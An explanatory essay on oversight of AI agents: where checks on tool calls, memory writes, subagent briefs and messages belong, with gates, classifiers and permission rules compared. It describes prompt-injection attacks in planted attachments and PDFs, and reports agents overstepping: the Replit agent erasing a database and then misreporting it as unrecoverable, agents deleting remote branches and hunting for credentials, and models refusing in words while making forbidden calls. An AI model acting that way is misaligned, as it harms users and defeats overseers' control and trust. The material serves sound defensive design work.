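# Where the action boundary of an AI agent should be drawn for oversight

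## What an AI agent puts out, and what it means to check it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Companies use agents to write and repair software, answer customers, process paperwork and investigate faults in their own computer systems. A person reads a chatbot's text and decides what to do, but an agent can run the command or send the email itself. Whoever is responsible for the agent therefore has to decide which of its outputs need a check before they take effect. The *action boundary* is the line between the outputs that get this check and those that do not.

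People disagree about where to draw the action boundary, partly because an agent produces more than commands. It also produces reasoning, files, notes for its own later use, instructions to other agents, messages to people, and computing costs.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Everything else happens through the *harness*, the software around the model that runs tools for it, keeps its memory and starts further agents. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, a coding agent from the AI company OpenAI. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes a response. If the response contains a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder", the harness carries it out, adds the result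 to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model responds without a tool call, and that response goes to the user.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example of the loop behind Claude Code, a rival coding agent. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model outputs a request to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests two files, and the harness returns their contents. Next, the model requests an edit and a second test run, which passes, and it ends by telling the user that the bug is fixed. Only the edit changed the program, but the model output that request in the same form as the others, as a few lines of text for the harness to carry out.

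Some of the model's writing also comes back to it as input. In Codex, the harness puts the reasoning from one step into the prompt for the next. When the record grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Claude Code does something similar, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. An overseer who typed "do not touch the production database" at the start cannot assume that the instruction is still in the model's input two hundred steps later.

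### The outputs, and what each can reach

| Output | Whom or what it can affect | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Scratchpad*: text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts | The model's own next steps, and anyone who reads the reasoning | From the next step onward |
| Final message | The person or program that receives it | On delivery |
| Tool call | Whatever the tool reaches: files, databases, accounts, other people | As soon as the harness runs it |
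| File edit | The project, and whoever later opens or runs the file | At once for the agent, later for everyone else |
| *Memory write*: anything the agent stores for a later session | Later sessions of this agent, or of others that share the store | Whenever a later session reads it |
| Instruction to a *subagent*, a second agent that does part of the task | The subagent, and everything its tools reach | As soon as the subagent starts |
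| Use of time, computing and money | Whoever pays or waits | Throughout the run |

The rows overlap. In Claude Code, for example, the agent edits files, writes memory notes and starts subagents through tool calls. A check on tool calls therefore covers all three, although it may not distinguish a memory note from an ordinary edit to a text file.

The scratchpad is the hardest output to classify. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts reasoning text as an action, along with tool calls and final answers. It then distinguishes actions with external effects, those that change state, transmit data or expose information outside the agent. Reasoning text has no such effect by itself, but it shapes the tool call that follows.

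When an agent edits files, a reviewer can make the mistake of reading only its closing message, such as a statement that it added the requested file, without checking the file itself. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes on the user's machine, and that the closing message mostly signals the end of the turn.

Memory lets an agent's output affect later sessions. Claude Code keeps notes between sessions by default when it runs on a user's own machine. According to Anthropic, the model chooses what to save, and the harness loads up to 200 lines of the notes' index at the start of every later conversation. The notes stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them. Session transcripts are deleted after a set period, so a note can remain after the only record of why the agent wrote it is gone.

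Subagents raise a similar difficulty within a single run. A Claude Code subagent normally starts a fresh conversation with a brief from the first agent. It loads the project's standing instructions, but it doesn't see what the first agent has read or what the user has said, and it returns only its final response. If the first agent leaves a restriction out of the brief, the subagent has no other way to learn about it. Anyone who follows only the first agent's conversation sees the brief and the reply, but not what the subagent did in between.

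Unlike the agent's other outputs, the bill has no text to inspect. Each step costs little, so the harm comes from the total. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists running up a bill as one of attackers' goals and calls it "Denial of Cash". An open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can also run up a bill without an attacker, because it can keep the loop going for a long time. Developers who build on Claude Code's loop can cap the number of tool-use rounds and the spending, but Anthropic gives the default for each as "No limit".

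### Output, decision and action

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates three events that are easy to confuse. Its example is a state revenue department that uses three agents to handle citizens' grievances. An intake agent reads the complaint and its attachments. A department agent looks up the file and drafts a response. An action agent updates the record, sends the notice and can refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees.

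One complaint arrives with a scanned attachment that contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees and close the file. The model can read the instruction, but a human reader can't see it. This is a *prompt injection*, text planted in material the agent reads and meant to redirect it. The intake agent summarises the attachment faithfully. The department agent treats the summary as part of the file and asks the action agent, which has the refund tool, to issue the refund. No component has malfunctioned, but the refund is about to be paid without any official having decided to pay it.

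The *output* here is the model's sentence, "process the refund", which is information that a filter can read. The *decision* comes when a planning component adopts the sentence as its next step, and the control for it is a rule about what the planner may decide and on what grounds. The *action* is the call to the refund tool with credentials that can move money. The authority the calling agent holds at that moment is what matters. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that if a harness passes the model's text straight to the tool as a command, the system has no governance, whatever filters surround it.

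This verdict is severe because the plain agent loop nearly fits the description. The loop has no separate planner, so the model makes the decision and produces the output in the same step, when it writes a tool call. That leaves only the gap between the request and its execution for a check. Yan and colleagues call this gap the commitment point and place their check there.

A second gap can open between a call's execution and its *commit*, the moment when its effect becomes lasting or visible outside and the harness can no longer undo it. A payment commits almost as soon as it runs. An edit to a private working copy of a program may wait days to be merged, and the harness can discard it until then. So "before it takes effect" can mean before the call runs or before its result becomes final, and there is more to check at the later point.

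### Five things an overseer can do with an output

An overseer can block an output, hold it for approval, watch it, log it or make it reversible. Products mix these controls, and developers can't always tell from a control's name which kind they are getting.

Blocking an output requires a *gate*, a check that can stop the output before it takes effect. In Claude Code, developers can forbid a tool outright or attach their own code to inspect each call before it runs. A refusal does not end the run. Anthropic explains that the model receives the rejection as the result of its call, then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A gate therefore blocks only that action, and the overseer still has to deal with whatever the model proposes next.

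Holding an output postpones the decision on whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, uses the example of a tool that cancels a customer's order. When the model calls the tool, the harness records an interruption and saves the state of the run instead of executing the call. A person or an automatic policy then approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from the same point, possibly much later. The approver can also be another model. Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier approves or rejects the permission requests that would otherwise go to the user.

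A *monitor* reads outputs and may raise an alarm, whether or not it can stop anything. The difference between a monitor and a gate can depend on one setting. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a check on the user's input runs alongside the model by default, which saves time. OpenAI notes that the model may already have consumed tokens or run tools by the time the check triggers. A developer must change the setting to make the model wait until the check has finished.

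In the same toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. In a refund system built this way, the department agent would be in the middle and get neither check, even though its request starts the payment. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that creates the side effect.

Logging preserves the *trajectory*, the ordered record of everything an agent read, wrote and did in a run, so that someone can later work out what happened. It does not prevent any action. Darapaneni and colleagues want an entry for each handoff between agents, showing the authority that one agent requested for the next, the authority it was able to pass on, and the source of the instruction. In the refund case, the source field would hold "retrieved content", so a reviewer could see that the order to pay did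 not come from an official.

A harness can undo an agent's output only if it has kept a copy of what was there before. Claude Code saves the state of the files it edits and lets the user rewind to an earlier point. According to Anthropic, rewinding covers edits the agent makes with its own editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands or most edits by subagents. The harness may therefore be able to reverse a change made with an editing tool but not the same change made by a shell command. Effects outside the machine are harder to undo. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that "a refund reversed has still been received", and they describe whether an action is reversible as a judgement about the world.

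### An outage, step by step

The refund case needs an attacker. The next one does not. The original comes from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, and has neither the memory note nor the subagent. A company's service has gone down, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. The agent takes five steps:

1. It reads the application logs. Among the error messages is an access key, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it use one of the company's services.
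2. It writes a summary of the failures.
3. It stores a note in memory, so that a later session can recognise the same fault.
4. It briefs a subagent to work on part of the repair and includes the relevant findings.
5. It posts an update to the on-call team's chat channel.

Each step is easy to justify. The agent needs the logs to diagnose the outage, and the engineer wants a summary. Memory is meant for keeping track of recurring faults. The subagent needs the findings to do its part, and the team expects updates.

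If the summary quotes an error line that contains the key, the note, the brief and the post may each repeat it. The post would then show the key to everyone in the channel and store it on the chat provider's servers. By then the key may also be in memory, where later sessions can read it, and in the prompt of a subagent with its own tools. Deleting the post does not help with anyone who has already read it. The company can cancel the key and issue a new one, but only after somebody notices the leak.

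### Five views of where the line belongs

The simplest proposal is to check every tool call, since tool calls turn the model's text into effects and the harness already handles each one. Others would check only *consequential actions*, meaning actions that change something outside the run, outlast it or deliver a result to someone, so that reviewers can save their attention for those. A third proposal is to track information by having the harness attach a *provenance label* to each piece of data. The label records where the data came from and stays with whatever the agent derives from it, including notes and messages. A fourth is to judge the whole task and hold back its effects until they have been checked together. The last proposal relies less on checking outputs and would limit in advance what the agent can reach and spend, so that a bad output can do little harm.

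## The view that every tool call should be checked

Apart from messaging its user, an agent changes nothing in the world until the harness carries out a tool call. People who want a gate on every tool call start from this fact. Ordinary code can read a tool call, so the gate does not have to interpret the model's reasoning or guess its intentions. In Claude Code, the same gate also covers file edits, memory notes and subagents.

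### The reference monitor

The argument is much older than language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Locks and guards kept outsiders away, but they didn't protect against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed controlling what each program could access.

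The central idea is the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that stands between programs and everything they might use. Whenever a program tries to read a file, write to a device or start another program, the monitor checks the request against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

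A Honeywell operating system of the time failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The check was therefore not always invoked. Anderson argued that the operating system could not itself count as the monitor, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly.

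*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) named the second requirement *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper also recommended that systems list what is permitted and refuse everything else, because users complain when a designer forgets to permit something, but nobody may notice access that a designer forgot to forbid.

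In an agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted program, its tool calls are the requests, and the monitor belongs in the harness. A second language model would make a poor monitor by Anderson's standard, because nobody can analyse and test one completely. The strict version of this view is therefore that ordinary code should do the checking.

### The Command Gate

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe such a check and call it the Command Gate. The designer first writes down a finite set of action types, *A*, and the parameters each one takes. Their example is a research assistant that can retrieve, read and summarise documents, write to memory, send email, and release confidential material through an explicit step. Each action then goes through three stages:

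1. **Propose.** The model picks one action from *A* and fills in its parameters, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email.
2. **Decide.** A policy checker with no language model in it computes a function σ(action, parameters, context), whose value is either *allow* or *deny*. The context includes the user's identity, the scope of the session and any labels on the data.
3. **Execute.** If the value is *allow*, a trusted piece of code translates the proposal into the real tool call. The model never writes that call itself.

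Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a PDF to email a private key to an outside address. The model may follow the instruction and propose the email. If it does, the checker finds material labelled confidential in the body and no release step before it, so it returns *deny*.

Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem. If σ is deterministic, contains no language model and mediates every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action to execute if it is outside *A* or σ returns *deny* for it. This follows almost immediately from the conditions, because an action that has to pass σ can't execute when σ returns *deny*. Meeting the conditions is difficult, because someone has to write code that intercepts every action and a policy that forbids what its author meant to forbid.

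The theorem guarantees only authorization. As Bhattarai and Vu point out, an agent with permission to send email can still send harmful email. In the outage described earlier, a gate that permits chat posts and memory notes, and has no labels to check, lets both through with the access key in them. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned that focusing narrowly on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system.

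Bhattarai and Vu argue against leaving the decision to a trained model, because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it retrieves as one stream of text, with nothing to prove where any part came from. An attacker can imitate whatever features a trained filter treats as signs of a trusted source, so the filter will always have some chance of failing. That chance might be tiny, and they don't estimate it. They consider even a 5% success rate for attackers too high, since a single success can expose credentials.

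### Allow, ask and deny

Commercial coding agents already have a simpler gate of this sort. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an *allow* rule lets a matching call run, an *ask* rule holds it for a person's approval, and a *deny* rule blocks it. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service therefore overrides a rule that allows one of them. A deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the model's input.

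The harness enforces these rules regardless of how the model interprets them. Anthropic contrasts them with instructions in a prompt, which influence what the model attempts but do not change what the harness permits. Codex has nearly the same scheme for commands that run outside its *sandbox*, which restricts what a running program can reach. OpenAI's *Rules* calls the three outcomes "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden", and when several rules match, the strictest applies. Developers can attach examples of commands that should and should not match a rule, and Codex tests the rule against them when it loads the rule.

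Under such a scheme, code checks every call against the rules, and people review only the calls that the rules flag for them. This filtering matters because reviewers who face too many requests start approving them without reading. Claude Code also usually runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without a permission prompt.

Prompts for other commands often include the option "Yes, and don't ask again". For a shell command, this saves a permanent rule that applies to later sessions in the same project. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for programmers, recommends that approval for an action with serious effects should cover only that exact action, expire after a short time (15 minutes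 in the example) and lapse if anything relevant has changed since the person gave it.

### What happens when the limits are only words

Telling an agent what not to do and reading its replies for signs of trouble can fail to prevent or reveal harm, though it takes less work than checking every tool call. The UT Austin slides describe a case from July 2025 in which SaaStr was building an application with an agent from the software firm Replit and had repeatedly told it not to change the code. On the ninth day, the agent ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. It could do this because the instruction was only text and the agent had working credentials for the database. It then falsely reported that the data could not be restored.

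*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested for a similar split between words and actions under controlled conditions. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were given simulated tools in six fields, such as finance and medicine, and then asked for data they were not supposed to access. The tool calls and the final message were scored separately. All six models sometimes refused in the message after making the forbidden call. Even when the system prompt told the model to verify that each action was authorized, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of those runs.

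How often models refused in words but also attempted a forbidden call varied widely with the model and the prompt. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude. An overseer who counted only verbal refusals would have greatly overestimated how often GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in this setting.

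Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The final message comes after the calls, so a model may have fetched the data, recognised the problem and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the query itself was the violation, which is fair where access alone is forbidden. The simulated tools also returned everything without requiring a password, which few real systems would do. Claude scored well overall largely because it often didn't use tools. With no special prompt, it made no call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

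The experiment also tested a gate, implemented in code, that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. With the gate, the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than 10 points. The Command Gate theorem would lead one to expect both results.

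*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares written limits with enforced ones more directly. Each of 200 tasks tempted a model to use a tool outside its role, for instance by claiming that the request came from the chief financial officer. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools. In one condition, it got no guidance. In another, the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others. In a third, a program between the model and the tools hid the forbidden ones and checked each call again before running it.

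| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, no guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites 48.5–68.5% as the failure rate of limits stated in a prompt. That is the rate with no limits stated, and Uppala's abstract makes the same mistake. With limits stated in the prompt, the failure rate is 4–37%. The zeros are not really measurements, because a model can't choose a tool that the program has hidden and would refuse to run.

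Even the corrected figures probably overstate the problem for some models. Uppala required a tool call on every task, so the models could not decline. In a separate test that allowed declining, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. Also, all three models are small, and Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt.

Lee and Lee ran their own test on trade certificates, using nine configurations, some with newer models. The task was to keep the names of exporters and buyers confidential. In adversarial trials with only a written instruction, three configurations never revealed a protected name in their answers, while a small open model did so in 47 of 60 trials. Good models can follow such an instruction well, but an overseer has to find out which ones do.

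Lee and Lee also checked whether the names reached the model. With only the written instruction, the names reached it in all 105 cases, necessarily, because nothing removed them. When code stripped the name fields from the tool's result, none did. A gate that checks only outgoing calls would have missed the names, because the call was legitimate and the sensitive part was in the reply. But the code failed in all seven test cases where a detectable name appeared outside the designated fields, such as in free text.

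### One tool that can do everything

The main difficulty for this view is the *shell*, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. The harness counts a shell command as one call to one tool, but that command can delete files, send data over the internet, install software or run a program of any length. Permission to use the shell is therefore close to permission to do anything the machine can do.

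Developers have tried to apply their rules to the separate parts of a command. When several commands are joined together, Claude Code splits them and requires permission for each part. OpenAI's Codex does the same for simple chains, but if a script contains variables, loops or similar features, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as a single call. The same operation can be written in many ways, and a rule based on text will match only some of them. Anthropic says that a deny rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program", and it calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments fragile.

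Even with better parsing, a rule that allows the command for running a project's tests also allows whatever the tests do, and the agent may have written them a few steps earlier. Once a program is running, it can contact other services by itself. The UT Austin slides give the example of a grading program that connects to the university's course system. That connection is not a tool call, so no permission rule applies to it. The gate checks only the command that starts the program, so it does not meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

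Anderson had met the same difficulty, and judged that existing machines could support a secure query system, in which users look things up in a database, as long as those users couldn't do general programming. For general programming, the check had to sit underneath the programs, in the hardware and the core of the operating system. Sandboxes for coding agents also put the check underneath the programs, but they don't replace the gate. According to the University of Vermont, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's separate tool for reading files. Only the permission rules control that tool.

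### Narrower tools and what they cost

Defenders of the gate reply that the agent should have narrow tools whose parameters code can check, instead of a general shell. The refund agent from the earlier example needs a tool that takes a case number and an amount, and a few lines of code can verify that the case exists and the amount is no more than 5,000 rupees. For web access, Anthropic suggests blocking the shell's download commands and giving the agent a separate fetching tool with a list of approved sites. It adds that the fetching tool achieves little if the agent can still reach any address through the shell.

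Bhattarai and Vu reject the objection that a finite list of actions is too restrictive. They argue that every useful deployment restricts its agent somehow, and that an explicit list is better than hoping the model infers the limits. They say designers can add an action for any legitimate purpose, as long as none of the actions is free-form execution. Bhattarai and Vu accept that the gate will sometimes block legitimate work. They report no measurements, but their targets for future tests are to block fewer than 5% of acceptable actions and to reduce the rate of completed tasks by less than 10%.

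Uppala measured success rates on 140 ordinary requests that the permitted tools could satisfy. Compared with showing the model every tool, hiding the forbidden ones raised Llama's success rate from 74% to 82%, lowered Qwen's from 59% to 49%, and left Claude Haiku's almost unchanged at under 20%. Because the permitted tools were sufficient for every request, these figures don't measure the harm of removing a tool that the agent needs.

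How much an agent loses by being limited to narrow tools depends on its job. An agent that handles refunds or looks up orders loses little, because someone can list in advance nearly everything it should do. That is harder for a coding agent, whose work is general programming. Replacing its shell with a tool that only runs the tests would keep it useful, but the tests are programs that the agent can edit, so it could still do much of what the designer meant to prevent. Without such a tool, the agent could still write a fix, but someone else would have to test it.

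## The view that only consequential actions should be checked

A gate on every tool call has to check a shell command that lists a folder as well as one that erases a database. Some designers would rather check only consequential actions and let everything else through.

The argument starts from the observation that agents spend most of their time reading and searching. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 958 Claude Code and Codex runs on office and programming tasks, half of them with planted attacks. A run averaged about 25 tool calls, but only about three outputs met the paper's definition of a consequential action, and some of those were messages. An overseer who checks only these has roughly an eighth as much to review. The true share may be higher, because a language model picked out the consequential actions, and the code that verified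 its picks could confirm that each one was in the record but could not detect any the model had missed.

Reviewers also have limited attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, or about 32 for each one they reject. This suggests that a reviewer has to get through many routine requests to reach one worth refusing. It doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the prompts probably concerned safe commands. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that uniform oversight either greatly slows routine work or lets a serious decision through.

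Sorting by effect could also help with the shell. A rule based on a command's text misses the same operation written another way, whereas a check on what the command does should catch both versions. But for general programming, working out what a command does usually requires another language model, which lacks the exactness that Bhattarai and Vu wanted from a checker made of ordinary code.

### Three tests that can disagree

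Designers usually ask whether an action can be undone, whether it affects outside systems, and whether it exceeds what the user authorized, and these tests often give the same result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The command was destructive, targeted a system beyond the user's machine, and went further than the request clearly allowed.

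In other cases the tests conflict. Suppose an agent changes a price in a shared file that keeps its old versions. Anyone can restore the old price, but a colleague may quote the new one to a customer first. If the agent instead emails a customer that a form has arrived, nobody can take the email back once the customer has read it, but almost nothing depends on it. A strict reversibility rule would let the price change through and hold the email for approval.

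The authorization test can catch actions that the other two miss. In another incident from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine's settings for other access tokens. The search changed nothing and sent nothing out, but the user had not offered those credentials, and they might have belonged to a different task. Authorization can also allow an action that fails both of the other tests. Claude Code's default rules treat a user's instruction to "force-push this branch" as consent, even though this overwrites the history on the server.

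Combining the tests doesn't remove the difficulty. A system that checks an action when any test flags it will hold the trivial email, and one that checks only when every test flags it will miss the search for tokens. Many designers therefore also consider how bad a mistake would be. AWS sorts actions by impact as well as reversibility. The agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone, must keep an operator informed of medium-risk ones, and needs approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. Read literally, this rule still requires approval for the trivial email, because sending it is irreversible.

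### A formal definition

Liu and colleagues give a more exact account of what to check. They write a run as a sequence of events, τ = ⟨e₁, …, eₙ⟩. Each event is a piece of thinking, a message, a tool call or an observation, which is whatever a tool returned. A *boundary action* is a complete message or tool call, not yet sent or run, that could have at least one of three effects:

- an external action, which changes another system or sends information to another party
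- a persistent state modification, which creates, edits or deletes something that remains after the run
- a final result submission, which delivers an answer or a piece of work to a user or another system

The definition depends on what a call could do, whatever tool it uses. In one of the benchmark's tasks, an agent compares a shop's refunds with its orders, payments and returns. It issues two refunds and reports that the shop had already refunded another order. Each refund and the report are boundary actions, but reading the shop's records is not.

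Before the j-th boundary action takes effect, a checker receives Uⱼ = ⟨I, Pⱼ, bⱼ⟩ and answers PASS or BLOCK. *I* is what the agent started with, including its instructions, memory and available tools. *Pⱼ* is the record of messages, tool calls and observations up to that point, and *bⱼ* is the pending action in full detail. The checker can block only boundary actions, but it can use the agent's earlier outputs as evidence. For instance, it can't stop the agent from reading a suspicious document, but it can consider the document when the agent later tries to make a payment.

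The definition excludes reads, scratchpad text and the starting of a subagent. Reads have none of the three effects. Scratchpad text is also excluded from the checker's evidence, because harnesses record it inconsistently. On this view, starting a subagent needs no separate check, because the subagent's messages and tool calls are checked whenever they could have an effect.

Under this view, the agent in the outage described earlier could read the log containing the access key and put the key in its brief to the subagent without a check. Checks would apply to the memory note, the chat post and the delivery of the summary to the engineer. A defender can say that the key does no harm in the subagent's prompt until the subagent sends or stores it, but that is right only if there is a check at every later point where the key could be sent or stored, and each check recognises the key. The argument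 also requires reading to be harmless, which Cartagena and Teixeira deny for data that an agent has no permission to see.

This definition is harder to apply in a harness than it was for the researchers, who identified boundary actions in finished recordings. A harness must determine, before a call runs, whether it could have a lasting effect.

### Which calls auto mode checks

Anthropic has put this view into practice in auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier answers most permission requests in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Anthropic sorts tool calls into three tiers:

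1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without review. So do calls that match the user's own allow rules.
2. File edits inside the project folder run without review, because developers can inspect them through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside services, subagent starts and file operations outside the project.

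Some actions in the first two tiers are still checked. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists protected locations where even an edit inside the project goes to the classifier. They include the folder that stores the project's version history, files that run automatically when a shell starts, and most of Claude Code's own settings. By default, the harness also prompts the user the first time the agent tries to read outside the project with its file tools.

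Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Otherwise, a user who had once allowed every shell command would have switched off the classifier for the most dangerous tool. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and many of those rules permitted arbitrary code. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one test command, stay in force. The user's deny and ask rules also apply before the classifier checks the call.

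If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's explanations and nearly all tool results. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already approved something. It withholds tool results because attackers plant instructions there.

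Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on a set of cases in which agents had overstepped when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. With only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The user's messages are included as evidence of consent.

This is almost the reverse of the design in *Blocking at the Boundary*, where the checker reads everything the tools returned. Anthropic accepts that its classifier will lack some context. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. In the outage, it would receive the text of the chat post but not the log that the key came from, so it could identify the key only by its appearance.

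### Block rules and consent

The classifier judges each call against written rules. As first described, the default set had more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- destroying or leaking data, such as mass-deleting cloud storage or sending internal data outside
- weakening security, such as disabling logging or changing the agent's own permissions
- crossing trust boundaries, such as running code from an outside source or searching for usable credentials
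- bypassing review or affecting other people, such as releasing software to customers or altering jobs that the agent didn't create

The security rules are based on more than reversibility and reach. Switching off logging is easy to reverse and may affect only one machine, but the overseer loses the record of whatever the agent does next. A later rule stops the agent from writing to its own session transcripts, presumably for the same reason.

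Under most of the rules, a user can override a block by consenting to the exact action, so "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push. Users can also add restrictions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow, until the user lifts the restriction. Like any early instruction, the restriction can disappear when the harness shortens the record, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

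The classifier has proved weak at judging consent. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission for an action that the words did not cover.

### A trust boundary that users can set

Whether an action reaches "outside" depends on which places auto mode trusts. By default, it trusts the working folder and the remote repositories (stores of a project's code and its history) already configured for that folder when the session starts. It treats everything else as external, including the company's other repositories and its cloud storage, until someone adds them to a list of trusted places. The entries are written in ordinary prose, and Anthropic suggests writing them as one would describe the company's systems to a new engineer.

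The classifier ignores trust settings stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise mark its own destinations as safe. A company can centrally set entries that its developers cannot delete, but a developer can still add an exception that overrides one of the company's ordinary block rules. To set a firm limit, the company has to use either a deny rule, which the harness applies before it runs the classifier, or what Anthropic calls a hard denial.

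In August 2026, Anthropic announced hard denials, which neither an exception nor the user's explicit request can override. By default, they block sending code or secrets to an external destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier therefore no longer has to judge whether the user consented to this kind of action, which is the judgement it most often got wrong. It still has to recognise that the data is sensitive and the destination is external.

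The classifier now also takes into account whether the agent is *pushing* (uploading its changes) to a public, private or trusted repository. As Anthropic points out, the same push can be routine or a leak, depending on the destination. The classifier can't always determine which kind of repository it is, because it doesn't receive the output of commands that look this up. It normally treats a repository as private unless the address, the name or something the user wrote indicates otherwise.

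When a command could discard unsaved work, the harness now checks whether any is present before the command runs and gives the classifier the result. The command's text doesn't show this, because the same command might destroy a day's work in one folder and nothing in another.

Anthropic has also relaxed some rules. The original set blocked pushes directly to the main branch, the version of the code that the rest of a team builds on. By autumn 2026, the defaults allowed pushes to any branch of the working repository except those whose names indicate that software is released from them. The classifier still checks pushes for secrets and other dangerous content. A bad change to the main branch affects colleagues as much as it did before, so Anthropic changed its judgement of which effects justify an interruption.

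The list of block rules has grown to cover merging a change that no human has approved, disabling a test that guards a security feature, and deleting temporary files by a general pattern instead of by name. These rules would be hard to derive from three general tests without knowing how software teams work, and agents in other fields would need their own lists.

### Where the two lines differ

| Output | Boundary action, as Liu and colleagues define it? | Auto mode |
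|---|---|---|
| File read inside the project | No | Runs without review |
| Web fetch that only reads | No | Goes to the classifier, which allows it by default |
| Start of a subagent | No | Classifier reviews the brief |
| File edit inside the project | Yes | Runs without review, except in protected locations |
| Final message to the user | Yes | No review |
| Scratchpad text | No | No review |

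The two designs treat file edits differently. Liu and colleagues count an edit as consequential because it remains after the run. Anthropic allows it without a check because someone can inspect and undo it later, although that may be too late if another program has already run the file.

Anthropic also checks web fetches and the instructions given to subagents. A web fetch does more than read, because it sends an address to an outside server. Anthropic checks a subagent's instructions because they take the place of a user's message, so a task can look authorized when the user never asked for it.

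The final message matters most when the agent's job is to provide information. Liu and colleagues include corrupted results among the harms an attacker may seek, and an agent can deliver a false financial report without making a harmful tool call. Auto mode leaves the user to judge the message. This is reasonable when the user is a programmer who can test the code, but less so when another program acts on the answer.

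### Other vendors and official texts

Qwen Code, another coding agent, has a similar arrangement. According to its documentation page *Auto Mode*, deny rules, ask rules and narrow allow rules apply before a classifier, and the harness suspends allow rules that would permit any shell command. OpenAI's Codex has a permission mode called Auto-review, alongside its rules for particular commands. Developers decide in advance which actions need approval in both OpenAI's toolkit for building agents and AWS's guidance. AWS then enforces those decisions at a gateway before the agent can act. Classifying actions in advance makes the outcome predictable, but it works best when each tool does one kind of thing.

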